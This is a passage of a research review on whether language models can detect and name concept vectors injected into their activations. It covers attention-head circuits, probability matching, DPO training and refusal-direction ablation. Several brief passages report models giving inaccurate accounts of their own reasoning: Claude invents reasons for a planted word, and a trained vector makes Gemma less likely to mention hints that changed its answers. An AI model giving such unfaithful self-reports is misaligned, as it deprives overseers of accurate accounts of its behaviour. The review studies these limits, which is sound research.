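Random guessing among the ten positions would locate the word 10% of the time. All three models do better than this even when the labels are shuffled, so they don't depend on each position in the list always having the same label.

The "none" column is based on only 30 prompts per version, and with shuffled digits Llama named a position on 87% of the prompts where nothing had been injected. Llama's results are therefore better evidence about how a model locates an injection than about how it decides whether one occurred.

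### Gate heads

To decide which layers to search for these heads, Zou and colleagues examined the residual stream at the last position of the prompt, layer by layer. In the middle layers, trials in which the model would name a position began to separate from those in which it would answer "none". Information about which position was altered became clear only later, and abruptly, at what they call the transition layer (layer 24 in Qwen, 17 in Llama and 29 in Gemma). They searched the layers before the transition layer for heads that influence whether the model reports a change, and the transition layer for heads that select the position.

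The first search used activation patching on groups of heads. For each head, let $z^{\text{clean}}$ be its output at the last position without an injection and $z^{\text{inj}}$ its output with one. In a run without an injection, the researchers replaced the output with

$$z=z^{\text{clean}}+m\,(z^{\text{inj}}-z^{\text{clean}})$$

where $m$ is 1 for the chosen heads and 0 for the rest. The full set of ones and zeros is the mask, and the researchers trained it to make the model prefer some position over "none". A choice between 0 and 1 has no slope for training to follow, so each head also has an adjustable score. Only the 32 heads with the highest scores get $m=1$, but training adjusts the scores as though they had entered the formula directly. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. A second mask works in the opposite direction, choosing heads in an injected run whose return to normal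 makes the model answer "none".

This method selects the heads as a group, so it can include a head for what it adds to the others, even if changing that head alone has no effect.

| Trials on which the model names a position | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| No injection, gate heads set to injected outputs | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |
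| Injection | 62.3% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
| Injection, gate heads reset | 18.5% | 39.3% | 19.3% |

Resetting the gate heads brought the report rate most of the way back to its level without an injection, and in Llama it removed nearly the whole effect. Giving the heads their outputs from injected runs produced many reports even when nothing had been injected. The heads were chosen using only ordered digits, but the effects went in the same direction in the other five versions.

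The 32 heads make up only 2.8% to 4.2% of all the heads in each model, but they are a quarter of the heads in the layers searched in Llama and Gemma, and a seventh in Qwen. The researchers chose 32 because it was the smallest size they tried at which the selected heads clearly outperformed random heads from the same layers, in both directions and in all three models. The influence on reporting is therefore spread over many heads. The two masks, trained separately, share between 16 and 18 heads, so the group's membership also varies somewhat from one mask to the other.

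### Router heads

In the second search, Zou and colleagues reset one head at a time in injected runs and measured how much the accuracy fell. For nearly all heads, resetting made no difference. The exceptions, which they call router heads, were one head in Llama and two each in Qwen and Gemma, all in the transition layer.

After an injection, the router heads attend more to the token right after the altered word than to the altered word itself. In this prompt, that next token is usually the word "TOKEN" that begins the next entry. Earlier heads have presumably carried the disturbance to it, but the researchers didn't trace this step.

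They also forced the router heads to attend to the token after an unaltered word. Qwen then named that word's position on 63.2% of trials and Llama on 70.0%, while the models named the altered word's position on only 1.6% and 3.9%, respectively. Since nothing had been added at the new position, the information needed to name it must be available there even without an injection. The injection apparently changes where the router heads attend, and the label comes from the position they attend to.

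The effect was weaker in Gemma, where 36.0% of answers followed the redirected attention and 27.6% still named the altered word. With ordered digits, more answers named the altered word (46.7%) than followed the redirected attention (35.5%). Other parts of Gemma must therefore also carry information about the position.

### Patching both groups at once

The gate heads come before the router heads in the network, so resetting them might deprive the router heads of the input they need, and the model might answer "none" only because it no longer has a position to name. To test this, Zou and colleagues reset the gate heads in injected runs but set the router heads' outputs to what they would have been after an injection. Qwen still answered "none" on 76.3% of trials, Llama on 53.9% and Gemma on 73.7%, compared with 37.7%, 25.3% and 23.8% when nothing was reset. So information about the position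 isn't enough without the gate heads.

The router heads also don't trigger many reports on their own. When the researchers took the heads' outputs from a run with an injection and inserted them into a run without one, the rate of reports changed by no more than about six percentage points in any model.

A further experiment set the two groups against each other. Starting from a run without an injection, the researchers gave the gate heads the outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads those from an injection at another:

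| Share of trials on which the model named | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The router heads' position | 38.0% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
| The gate heads' position | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Each remaining position, on average | 1.1% | 4.1% | 2.0% |

When the models named a position, they mostly named the one supplied to the router heads. The result is less clear in Llama, where about a third of the answers named one of the other eight positions, nearly as many as named the router heads' position.

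The training of the first mask also favored this result. The researchers fixed the router heads' attention on the correct token while choosing the heads for this mask, so the search favored heads that make a report more likely over heads that help select the position, though it could find the former only if they existed. The experiment doesn't show that the models themselves separate the two functions this sharply. Zou and colleagues describe each group of heads as contributing mainly to one function, and resetting the router heads also reduces the number of reports somewhat.

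### Why some concepts are easier to locate

Some concepts are much easier for these models to locate than others, even though every injected vector has the same length relative to the activation. Zou and colleagues compared 100 concepts that each model locates well with 100 that it locates poorly. In Gemma, accuracy was 83.7% for the first group and 18.3% for the second. They wanted to know whether the easier concepts cause larger changes at the gate heads or whether the heads respond more strongly to changes of similar size.

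A head's response has two parts. First, it gives each position $t$ an attention score, the dot product of the key $k_t$ and the query $q$ divided by a constant $\sqrt d$. An injection can change the score through the key or through the query:

$$\Delta s_t=\frac{\Delta k_t\cdot q^{\text{inj}}+k_t^{\text{clean}}\cdot\Delta q}{\sqrt d}$$

The head then multiplies the values by the attention weights $a$ and an output matrix $W_O$. Its output can change because the values changed or because the weights did:

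$$\Delta o=W_O(\Delta V)^{\top}a^{\text{inj}}+W_O(V^{\text{clean}})^{\top}\Delta a$$

The first term in both equations, which contains the altered keys or values, mattered more. Removing the change in values from the gate heads lowered Gemma's accuracy on the easier concepts from 83.7% to 13.9%, while removing the change in attention weights lowered it only to 74.1%. So the gate heads work mainly by passing on altered content from earlier positions, and less by shifting attention among unaltered ones.

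In Qwen, the altered keys still raised the score at the token after the altered word by 1.70 on average for the easier concepts and by 0.32 for the harder ones. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the scores. If a head had spread its attention evenly over ten positions, a rise of 1.70 at one of them would increase that position's share from 10% to 38%, and a rise of 0.32 would increase it to only 13%.

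A dot product can be large because the key changed a lot or because the change points in the direction of the query. To separate the two, the researchers used singular value decomposition to split the key changes into independent components. The largest component accounted for most of the response. For the easier concepts, this component was 1.08 to 1.22 times as large as for the harder ones, depending on the model, but its projection onto the query was 1.20 to 1.80 times as large. The values showed the same pattern. Their components were 1.04 to 1.22 times as large, and their alignment with the attention weights was 1.13 to 3.85 times as high.

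Removing the five largest value components from every gate head lowered accuracy on the easier concepts from 48.3% to 5.1% in Qwen and from 83.7% to 13.5% in Gemma. Removing all the other components lowered accuracy by no more than four percentage points in any model. In Llama, removing the top five lowered accuracy only from 69.3% to 57.4%. Much of Llama's localization must therefore bypass these heads.

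These removals show that the leading components affect the answer, but not that alignment makes a concept easy to locate. The researchers never changed the alignment itself and left that test to future work. Size also had little chance to affect the results, because every injection had the same relative strength. Differences in size could come only from how the layers before the gate heads changed the vectors.

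### Random vectors, replaced words and preselected concepts

Zou and colleagues argue that the models respond to what the researchers inject, not just to the fact that something changed. Their main evidence is a control with 600 random vectors of the same length, in which Qwen named the altered position on 0.84% of trials, Llama on 6.71% and Gemma on none.

On the few trials where Qwen and Llama named a position after a random vector was injected, they were right about a quarter of the time, compared with one in ten by chance. Some information about the location of a random injection therefore reaches the answer in these two models, although it doesn't make them report injections more often.

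The comparison also favors the concept vectors. To choose them, the researchers tried almost every English word in each model's vocabulary, kept the 3,000 that the model located best in a quick test, and then kept the best 300 of those. The accuracies in the results table describe only these words. Even the 100 "harder" concepts come from the bottom of the 3,000, and Qwen located them on just 1.7% of trials, hardly better than random vectors. A fair test of whether concept directions are special would compare random vectors with concepts chosen without regard to how well the model locates them.

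It is also unclear how much meaning the vectors have. The researchers extracted each one at the layer where they injected it, which is the first layer in Llama and Gemma. At that depth, only one attention layer could have carried information about the concept to the token where they recorded the activation. Vectors from the middle of a network, such as those in the experiments on Claude and Gemma3-27B, probably represent the concept more fully.

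In the control that replaced one of the ten words instead of injecting anything, the concept word had no consistent advantage over a random one. So including the word in the input isn't equivalent to adding its vector.

All of these results come from testing each model at one injection layer and one strength, and no model had more than 12 billion parameters. Zou and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the gate heads contribute to free-form or unprompted reports, and whether they respond to other kinds of internal change.

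### Why attention mattered so little in Gemma3-27B

Macar and colleagues found that attention had almost no effect on detection. Three differences between their experiments and those of Zou and colleagues could explain this.

The first difference is where the vector is injected. In Gemma3-27B, the concept vector is already present where the model answers, so only the ten-word task requires attention to carry information from earlier positions. The ten-word task also injects the vector within the first few layers, so most of the network's attention layers can move its effects between positions, compared with fewer than half in Gemma3-27B.

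The form of the answer also differs. Naming one of ten positions requires the model to select a location, which is mainly what the router heads do. A free-form reply to "Do you detect an injected thought?" requires no such choice, so there is no reason to expect the router heads to matter for it. But the difference in answer form can't account for the gate heads, since they influence whether the model reports anything at all.

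The third difference is how the two teams searched. Macar and colleagues tested heads individually and reset attention layers one at a time. In the ten-word task, resetting heads individually revealed the router heads but not the gate heads, most of which have little effect alone. Resetting single layers might also have missed the gate heads, because no layer contains more than 12 of the 32 heads in either mask. Macar and colleagues could therefore have missed a similar group in Gemma3-27B, a possibility they leave open.

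The injection site is probably the most important of the three, because it alone determines whether the model needs attention to detect anything. But neither team varied it while keeping the rest of the design fixed, and neither searched for a group of heads chosen jointly in Gemma3-27B. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question about an injection at earlier positions, a design that falls between the other two, but they didn't look for the components responsible.

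The attention and MLP findings may also describe successive parts of one process. Heads could bring the disturbance from earlier tokens to the position of the answer, where MLP features weaken the default denial. Despite the similar names, gate heads carry the effects of an injection and make a report more likely, whereas gate features promote "No" and become inactive after an injection. This account is untested. Zou and colleagues didn't study how the MLP layers process what the gate heads deliver, so it isn't known whether their models have features that promote the answer "none" in the way Gemma's gate features promote "No".

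## One mechanism or several narrow ones

The work on Gemma3-27B points to MLP features, and the ten-word task points to attention heads. Both findings would make sense if models have several circuits that each support one narrow ability, rather than a general faculty of introspection. Some of these circuits would reuse machinery that developed for purposes unrelated to introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* calls this the most prosaic explanation of its results. The more ambitious alternative is a system that keeps a global record of the model's "thoughts" and can answer any question about them. Lindsey allows that such a system could exist but says his experiments provide no evidence for it.

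He suggests that some of the borrowed machinery might come from tracking what characters are thinking, which helps a model predict what they will say. The same tracking could help an assistant report its own "thoughts". There is also a precedent for circuits this narrow. In an earlier case study, Lindsey and colleagues found that a model seems to judge whether it knows a person or thing separately from retrieving facts about them, so it can answer a question about its own knowledge without inspecting that knowledge.

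If the abilities depend on separate circuits, they should work best at different layers, damaging one circuit should leave the other abilities intact, and training one ability shouldn't improve the rest. If they share one mechanism, the opposite should hold, and a model that does well on one test should tend to do well on the others.

### Two other tests on Claude

One of Lindsey's tests asks Claude either to repeat a sentence or to name the "thought" injected while it read that sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 did best when the injection was about two-thirds of the way through its layers, which was also the best layer for detecting injected thoughts. Lindsey takes the match as a sign that the two abilities share mechanisms.

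The match may have more to do with naming than with detection. Both tests count a trial as a success only if Claude names the concept, so a shared step that turns the vector into a word could give them the same best layer even if they had nothing else in common. Lindsey also extracted each vector at the layer where he injected it, so a layer may do well simply because it represents concepts clearly.

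In one test, Lindsey put a word into Claude's reply and asked Claude whether it had meant to say that word. Claude doesn't need to name anything to answer. It could work out afresh what it would have said, or consult the prediction it had stored just before the reply. The stored prediction evidently matters, because Claude disowned the word less often when Lindsey had injected the matching concept beforehand. When Claude accepted the word, it made up a reason for having thought of it.

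Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, this injection worked best slightly past the middle of the network. It was ineffective at the two-thirds layer, which was best in the other two tests. An injection can affect only the layers after it, and the layers after the two-thirds point are enough to detect an injected thought. If they were also enough to check whether a word was intended, injecting there should have worked. The check therefore probably needs components between the middle and the two-thirds point that detection doesn't need. Alternatively, the vectors from the later layer may not resemble an intention to say the word.

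To test control, Lindsey asked models to think about a word while copying an unrelated sentence. The basic effect appeared in every model, whatever its general ability, whereas detection was clearly strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1. Lindsey expects the mechanisms behind control to be very different from those behind detection, and doubts that they require introspection.

### Noticing an injection without knowing what it is

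The injected-thought test may combine two abilities, detecting an injection and identifying the injected concept. In *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, another version of their study of 821 concepts, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that detection in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B is content-agnostic, meaning that the models register that something unusual happened but not what it was. Both models often reported an injection but named the wrong concept.

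"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both Qwen and Llama, at 21.3% for Llama. When simply asked to "Name a word", Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%, so the guess looks like a default. Llama gives it only 0.01%, so a default doesn't explain why Llama guesses it so often. Even with "apple" excluded, Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

The wrong guesses also came sooner than the correct ones. With injections at layers 20 to 35, Qwen named a wrong concept about 12 words into its reply. It named the correct concept after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20, and after about 43 when it was at layer 35. Lederman and Mahowald infer that Qwen doesn't settle on a concept when it detects the injection, and that it tends to say "apple" unless the continuing injection pushes it toward the right word. They tested each combination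 of concept, layer and strength four times, and Qwen named the concept correctly every time in only 9 of 6,568 combinations.

The wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept, but the grading makes this weaker evidence than it seems. Lederman and Mahowald told the language model that graded the replies to be very lenient and to count anything in the same semantic neighborhood as correct. A guess of "weather" for "lightning" counted as a success, so the remaining errors were unrelated almost by definition. The low rate of correct naming is better evidence, because even with this lenient grading, Qwen named the concept on only 10.5% of trials with injections at layer 65.

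Detection and naming also depended differently on the injection layer. In Qwen, correct naming peaked when the injection was at layer 70. Lederman and Mahowald considered much earlier injections, around layers 25 to 35, the best evidence of direct detection. They contrast these layers with Claude's peak, two-thirds of the way through the model. However, Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if Claude gave the correct name, so Claude's later peak may partly reflect where naming works best.

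Gemma3-27B shows a similar division, with detection best after middle-layer injections and forced identification best after late ones. Macar and colleagues also found that, across 500 concepts, detection and identification were positively correlated only when the injection came in the middle-to-late layers.

Detection may still depend partly on content. Gemma detects some concepts far more often than others, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues could partly recover the injected concept from a smaller Qwen model's stored states. But a detector can respond more strongly to some concepts than to others and still signal only that something was injected, without identifying the concept.

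### Inferring an injection from the prompt

A model could also detect an injection without any access to its internal states. Suppose an injection of "blood" raises the probability a model assigns to text about blood. Its earlier reply, "Ok.", would then have a low probability, and the model might infer that someone had tampered with it. Lederman and Mahowald call this probability matching and compare it to working out that you're drunk because the room is spinning, as opposed to feeling drunk.

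One experiment compared an injected model's reports about itself with its reports about another model, whose only reply in a transcript is "Ok." If the reports came entirely from the oddness of the text, the injected model should say "yes" about the other model as often as about itself.

The results depended on the injection layer. With injections at layers 65 to 75, Qwen's third-person reports rose steeply and overtook its first-person reports at the highest strengths. With injections at layer 25 and a strength of 6, first-person reports were 51 percentage points more common than third-person reports. Llama's largest gap was 15 points. If the third-person rate captured everything except direct access, probability matching could account for most of Qwen's reports after late injections but far fewer after early ones.

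That estimate is doubtful because much of the gap seems to come from the third-person prompt being longer. Lederman and Mahowald therefore wrote a short one that asked Qwen to judge another model called "Chat". Qwen reported far more injections in Chat than it had with the long transcript, though often still significantly fewer than in itself. The size of the remaining gap varies so much with the wording that no single figure for the share due to probability matching is reliable. A general tendency to say "yes" to this kind of question could also produce third-person reports.

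A second experiment helps distinguish that tendency from probability matching. The researchers replaced "Ok." with the name of the concept, so that the model in the transcript responded to the setup with "Blood." Without an injection, Qwen said that the other model had received one on 58% of trials, and Llama on 29%, which is a reasonable inference from such a strange reply. Injecting "blood" into Qwen lowered its rate, to 34% at layer 45. A push toward "yes" would have raised the rate, whereas probability matching predicts the fall, because the injection makes "Blood" a more probable reply and so a less strange one. In Llama the rate rose slightly, so the result supports probability matching only in Qwen.

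The first-person version gave different results. When the researchers injected nothing, neither model reported an injection after its own reply of "Blood." When they did inject something, the odd reply made both models report injections more often, whereas probability matching predicts fewer reports. The results also count against the idea that the models use probability matching but attribute strange states to themselves more readily than to others. If that were so, the uninjected models should have reported more injections in the first person than in the third.

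The odd reply raised correct naming further, from 10.5% to 30.9% in Qwen with injections at layer 65 and from 4.5% to 17.1% in Llama at layer 50. Lederman and Mahowald take the larger effect on naming as a sign that the models detect an injection first and work out its content by other means. But the reply contains the answer, so a model that answers "yes" can copy the word from it. The improvement shows that models use such clues when they are available, but it provides little evidence about how they name a concept without them.

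Detection in these models therefore seems to have more than one source, at least one of which is inference from text. In the review *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeats existing experiments on a wide range of models, calls the overall results "fairly messy", and argues that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. If so, some of the narrow mechanisms behind the models' reports may not read internal states.

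### Training one ability and testing the others

Training offers another way to look for a shared mechanism. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained two small add-on sets of weights for Gemma 3 27B. One learned only to say whether a concept was present, while the other also learned to name it. They injected vectors at layer 42 of 62, at a strength of 1 and only over the prompt, so the injection stopped before the model began its reply. They then tested both versions on concepts that were not in the training data.

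| Version of Gemma | Injections detected | False positives | Concepts named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with an instruction to answer briefly | 37.2% | 75.4% | 0% |
| Trained on detection | 100% | 0% | 2.6% |
| Trained on detection and naming | 100% | 0% | 84.6% |

The model trained only to detect injections did so perfectly but had almost no ability to name the injected concept. A model can therefore have a reliable signal that something is present without being able to report what it is. The experiment doesn't test whether learning to name concepts also improves detection, because the version trained on naming was also trained on detection.

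Neither version improved significantly at controlling its activations when told to think about a word. Thompson and colleagues also asked about properties of the injected concept, such as whether it was living, where one might find it, or what its opposite was, and told the model not to name it. The trained versions did no better than the original. After an injection of "popes", the version trained on naming ignored the instruction and answered "Popes". It also called concrete and spears "living". The researchers tried only six concepts per question, too few to detect a modest improvement, but these answers look more like the vector directly causing the model to output a word than like the model reasoning about a concept.

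Thompson and colleagues conclude that detection and naming might involve separate faculties and that neither has much to do with the kind of self-model that interests theorists of consciousness. The first conclusion is plausible for the trained models but less certain for the original Gemma, because training may have built a new detector instead of strengthening an existing one. Training that rewards only "yes" and "no" also doesn't reward the model for connecting the detector to its vocabulary.

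One of their observations suggests that detection may depend on the content after all. In pilot tests on an untrained model, asking for a one-word answer significantly reduced detection. Like the commenter with the story about the playwright, they suspect that the model says "yes" mainly to bring up the concept. But a tendency to name the concept can't explain every detection. When Macar and colleagues used a prompt that rewarded detection and penalized any mention of a concept, both Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B still reported injections at moderate rates, with no false positives.

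### A format that many circuits can read

The best case for a shared mechanism comes from research on how models represent what they could say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic released in July 2026, draws on global workspace theory from neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain consists of many specialized processors, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace that they can all read. The paper looks for something with a similar function in language models and takes no position on whether they have experiences.

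Its main tool is the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers measured how a small change to the residual stream $h$ at one position $t$ affects the final layer at that position and every later one, $t'$. They averaged the result over positions and a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

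Applying this matrix to an activation and then unembedding the result gives the words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging picks out what the model is generally ready to put into words, even if nothing in the current context prompts it to. The J-space is the set of states made up of a few of these word directions.

The J-space matters for more than speech. When it was suppressed, models still spoke fluently and understood their input, but they struggled with complex internal reasoning. Its directions also connect to the model's weights more broadly than other directions do, as would be expected if many circuits wrote to it and read from it. Some of its contents appeared in situations that resemble Lindsey's tasks. When a model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have, "damn" appeared in the J-space, and when words that went against a model's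 preferences were written into its reply, "BUT" appeared there.

Lindsey's concept vectors come from the moment before Claude starts talking about a word, so they probably overlap a good deal with the J-space. That would explain how one injection can influence many tasks. Naming a thought, thinking about aquariums and checking whether a word was intended could all draw on the same representation.

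Even with a shared format, several narrow circuits could read the same word directions for different tasks. There is also some reason to doubt that detection depends on this format. At a suitable strength, Claude detected the negatives of concept vectors about as well as the originals, but a state in the J-space is a sum of word directions with positive weights, so subtracting "bread" doesn't put "bread" there. This evidence isn't decisive, because the negative of one word direction may overlap with the directions of other words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also describes the lens as an incomplete approximation that finds only concepts corresponding to a single token.

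### Stages of one pathway can also come apart

Neuropsychologists often infer that two abilities depend on separate systems when one injury impairs only the first and another impairs only the second, a pattern called a double dissociation. Detection and identification nearly fit this pattern. In Gemma, resetting the gate features removed most detections but only a fifth of correct identifications. In Qwen3-235B, stopping the injection before the reply left detection almost unchanged but sharply reduced correct identification. However, these results come from different models, and the Qwen experiment withdrew an input instead of damaging a component. Even a clean double dissociation wouldn't show that the two abilities use separate mechanisms.

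Suppose an injection produces a single internal signal of strength 5. The model outputs "yes" if the signal exceeds 3, and it names the right concept if the signal exceeds 4, the strength of a rival word such as "apple".

| Change | Signal | Says "yes"? | Names the concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold for "yes" raised to 6 | 5 | No | Yes |
| Pull of "apple" raised to 6 | 5 | Yes | No |
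| Signal weakened | 3.5 | Yes | No |
| Signal weakened further | 2 | No | No |

The second and third rows together form a double dissociation, even though both abilities depend on the same signal. In the fourth row, damage to the shared signal affects only naming, because naming needs a stronger signal.

Gemma's circuit has some of this structure. Resetting the evidence carriers, the early features that respond to an injection, reduced both detection and forced identification, whereas resetting the later gates mainly affected detection. Some of the loss from resetting the carriers may reflect general damage to the model, but the simplest reading is that the two abilities share early features and have separate mechanisms only in the later stages.

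Lindsey's test with a word written into the model's response is stronger evidence for separate circuits than any comparison between detection and naming. The ability it tests seems to depend on layers that detection doesn't use, so the two abilities probably differ in how they read the injected state, not just in how they report it. But the comparison comes from only two models, Opus 4 and 4.1, and Lindsey didn't trace the components behind either ability. The two abilities could still share components later in the network, such as features that help produce a denial.

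## How training creates or strengthens detection

Developers build a chat model by pretraining a base model on a large body of text, then post-training it to act as an assistant. If the ability to detect injections first appears at a particular stage, the training done in that stage is a clue to how the mechanism arises.

The assistant version of Gemma3-27B distinguishes trials with an injection from trials without one, but the base version doesn't. Macar and colleagues looked for the training stage responsible in OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published a copy of the model after each stage.

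### Imitating answers and comparing answers

OLMo's post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. After SFT, OLMo still raised many false alarms, and it reported an injection 11.5 percentage points less often when there was one than when there was none. After the next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), false alarms fell to about zero, and OLMo reported an injection 9.8 points more often when there was one.

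DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that it needs neither a separate model to score answers nor a reinforcement learning loop. For a prompt $x$, preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

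Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ scales the bracketed difference. If training makes the preferred answer twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the bracket rises from 0 to $\log 4$ and the loss falls. SFT would reward only the increase in the preferred answer's probability. Researchers call the DPO loss contrastive because it depends on the difference between two answers.

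To find out which part of DPO matters, Macar and colleagues took the SFT version of OLMo and trained small add-on weights on 5,000 preference pairs, changing one ingredient at a time. They scored each result by the detection rate minus the false positive rate:

| Training added after SFT | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| Another contrastive loss, with a penalty for drifting from the frozen copy | +14.3 |
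| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 |
| DPO with half the preferences swapped at random | +0.6 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| SFT on the preferred answers, with a drift penalty | −15.6 |
| SFT on the rejected answers | −16.2 |
| DPO with every preference reversed | −21.8 |

Only contrastive training on correctly labeled pairs produced a clearly positive difference. Training the model to imitate the same preferred answers didn't help, with or without the drift penalty. DPO also worked when the researchers applied it directly to the base model (+8.4), so SFT isn't necessary.

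Detection doesn't seem to depend on training pairs about a particular subject. Training on only one kind of data gave gains of between 3.8 points (safety) and 14.9 points (multilingual text), and leaving out any one kind never removed the effect.

Macar and colleagues don't know how a contrastive loss produces detection, and the loss isn't enough by itself. With $\beta=0.5$, the difference in OLMo was −0.3. Their best DPO run on Gemma's base model reached only +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's assistant version.

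### The gate in the base model

Gemma's top gate feature promotes "No" until an injection suppresses it, and its upside-down V is much weaker in the base model. Resetting the MLP at layer 45 lowers detection more than at any other layer in the assistant version, but has no meaningful effect in the base model. Macar and colleagues conclude that post-training develops the gating mechanism rather than exposing one that already existed.

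That's plausible, but neither test is decisive. The researchers examined both versions with transcoders trained on the assistant version, which could miss a gate that the base model represents differently. The layer test also couldn't have found much, because an injection doesn't make the base model report injections more often, so there is no increase for a reset to undo.

A model can also hold information that its answers don't use. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on tasks unrelated to introspection. Simple classifiers could read the truth of negated statements from every model's activations almost perfectly, but several models' answers reflected it only after post-training. The base version of Gemma might likewise carry a usable trace of the injection. But post-training doesn't always improve the connection between activations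 and answers. It made answers worse on average when the task was to tell human from AI writing, and in the two models whose intermediate training stages were published, the change came during supervised fine-tuning.

### Removing the refusal direction

Post-training also teaches assistants to refuse some requests. Macar and colleagues suspected that this makes models deny having thoughts, so they removed the direction associated with refusal. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones to get a direction $r$. They then removed some of the residual stream's component along it:

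$$h'=h-w\,\frac{h\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r$$

The weight $w$ controls how much they removed, and they tuned it separately for 14 groups of layers.

At an injection strength of 2, this raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%. The share of trials on which Gemma also named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers didn't focus on stronger injections because the altered model's replies became less coherent at those strengths.

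A simpler version of the procedure also worked to some degree in five models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, including Gemma. Each model's largest improvement in detection rate minus false positive rate ranged from 14.6 points in OLMo to 58.2 in Gemma. These are the best results from many combinations of layer and strength, each with only ten control trials, and the average improvement in OLMo at strength 2 was negligible. Removing a random direction of matched size usually brought no improvement, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the gains.

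Refusal and the gate features seem to contribute separately to the model's "No" answers. After the refusal direction was removed, the top gate's activation still formed an upside-down V, and layer 45 remained the most important MLP layer. The refusal direction is also nearly perpendicular to the direction that best separates the averages of detected and missed concepts.

Claude shows a similar pattern. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that some older production models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and that versions trained to avoid refusals did better. Lindsey interprets this to mean that post-training can vary in how well it draws out an underlying ability.

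### Adding one trained vector

Macar and colleagues also trained a single bias vector, which they added to the output of one MLP layer on both injection and control trials. The training data covered 400 concepts, with ten injected and ten control examples for each. The target reply was "Yes, I detect an injected thought" with the concept's name for injected examples, and a plain denial for controls.

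On 100 concepts that weren't in the training data, a trained bias vector at layer 29 raised detection by 74.7 points and correct naming after a detection claim by 54.7 points, with no false positives. The vector is the same on every trial, so information about whether a concept was injected has to come from the rest of the network. The vector also has only 5,376 parameters, so training is unlikely to have built an entire detector inside it.

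The vector may still change which parts of the network produce the answer. The logit lens shows that it contains a general "YES" direction, which becomes prominent in layers 33 to 36. With the vector in place, the top gate is suppressed further, and more of the injection's effect on the answer passes through features in layers 58 to 61. Macar and colleagues think the vector mainly makes Gemma more assertive when it reports on itself, without changing the underlying mechanism.

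The vector's side effects support the first part of that interpretation. When the researchers wrote a reply on Gemma's behalf and asked whether Gemma had written it, the model recognized it as planted 36.3% of the time without the vector and 16.1% with it. On two sets of exam questions with planted hints, the vector also made Gemma less likely to mention a hint that had changed its answer. In both tests, Gemma's replies were about half as long or shorter with the vector. The vector therefore improves the report it was trained for without improving self-knowledge in general.

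### A hidden signal or a lower threshold

These improvements could come from a better internal signal or from a greater willingness to say "yes". Signal-detection theory separates the two. Sensitivity, written $d'$, measures how far apart the evidence on the two kinds of trial lies, and the criterion, $c$, measures how much evidence it takes to produce a "yes". Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use the standard formulas

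$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\bigl[z(H)+z(F)\bigr]$$

where $H$ is the detection rate, $F$ is the false positive rate, and $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. With the refusal direction removed, Gemma's rates of 63.8% and 7.3% give $d'\approx1.8$ and $c\approx0.55$.

If the original Gemma had the same sensitivity and only a stricter criterion, its 10.8% detection rate would imply a false positive rate of about 0.1% and a criterion of about 2.1. At that false positive rate, 100 control trials would have an 89% chance of producing no false positives. A looser criterion could therefore explain the entire improvement, even though the gap between the detection and false positive rates grew from 10.8 to 56.5 percentage points.

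The data don't show that sensitivity stayed the same, because a count of zero false positives doesn't pin down the original false positive rate. If that rate was one in a million, the original $d'$ was about 3.5, and removing the refusal direction lowered it.

A lower threshold can explain the refusal result only if there was a hidden signal. If the evidence were the same on injected and ordinary trials, lowering the threshold would raise both rates equally. The result therefore shows that something in the original Gemma already distinguished the trials, but it could be a detector or just a disturbance that makes the model less likely to answer "No".

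The same reasoning makes the OLMo results harder to interpret. The formulas assume that an injection shifts the evidence without making it more variable. Suppose instead that it doubles the spread and leaves the average unchanged:

| "Yes" when the evidence exceeds | Without injection | With injection | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 69% | −15 |
| +2 | 2% | 16% | +14 |

Changing the threshold reverses the sign of the difference without adding a new detector. The two differences are close to those for OLMo before and after DPO, so DPO might have done little more than change the default answer from "yes" to "no". The judge also counted incoherent replies as failures to detect, which could have pushed the SFT scores below zero. Factual control questions and random vectors at each training stage would help test this explanation.

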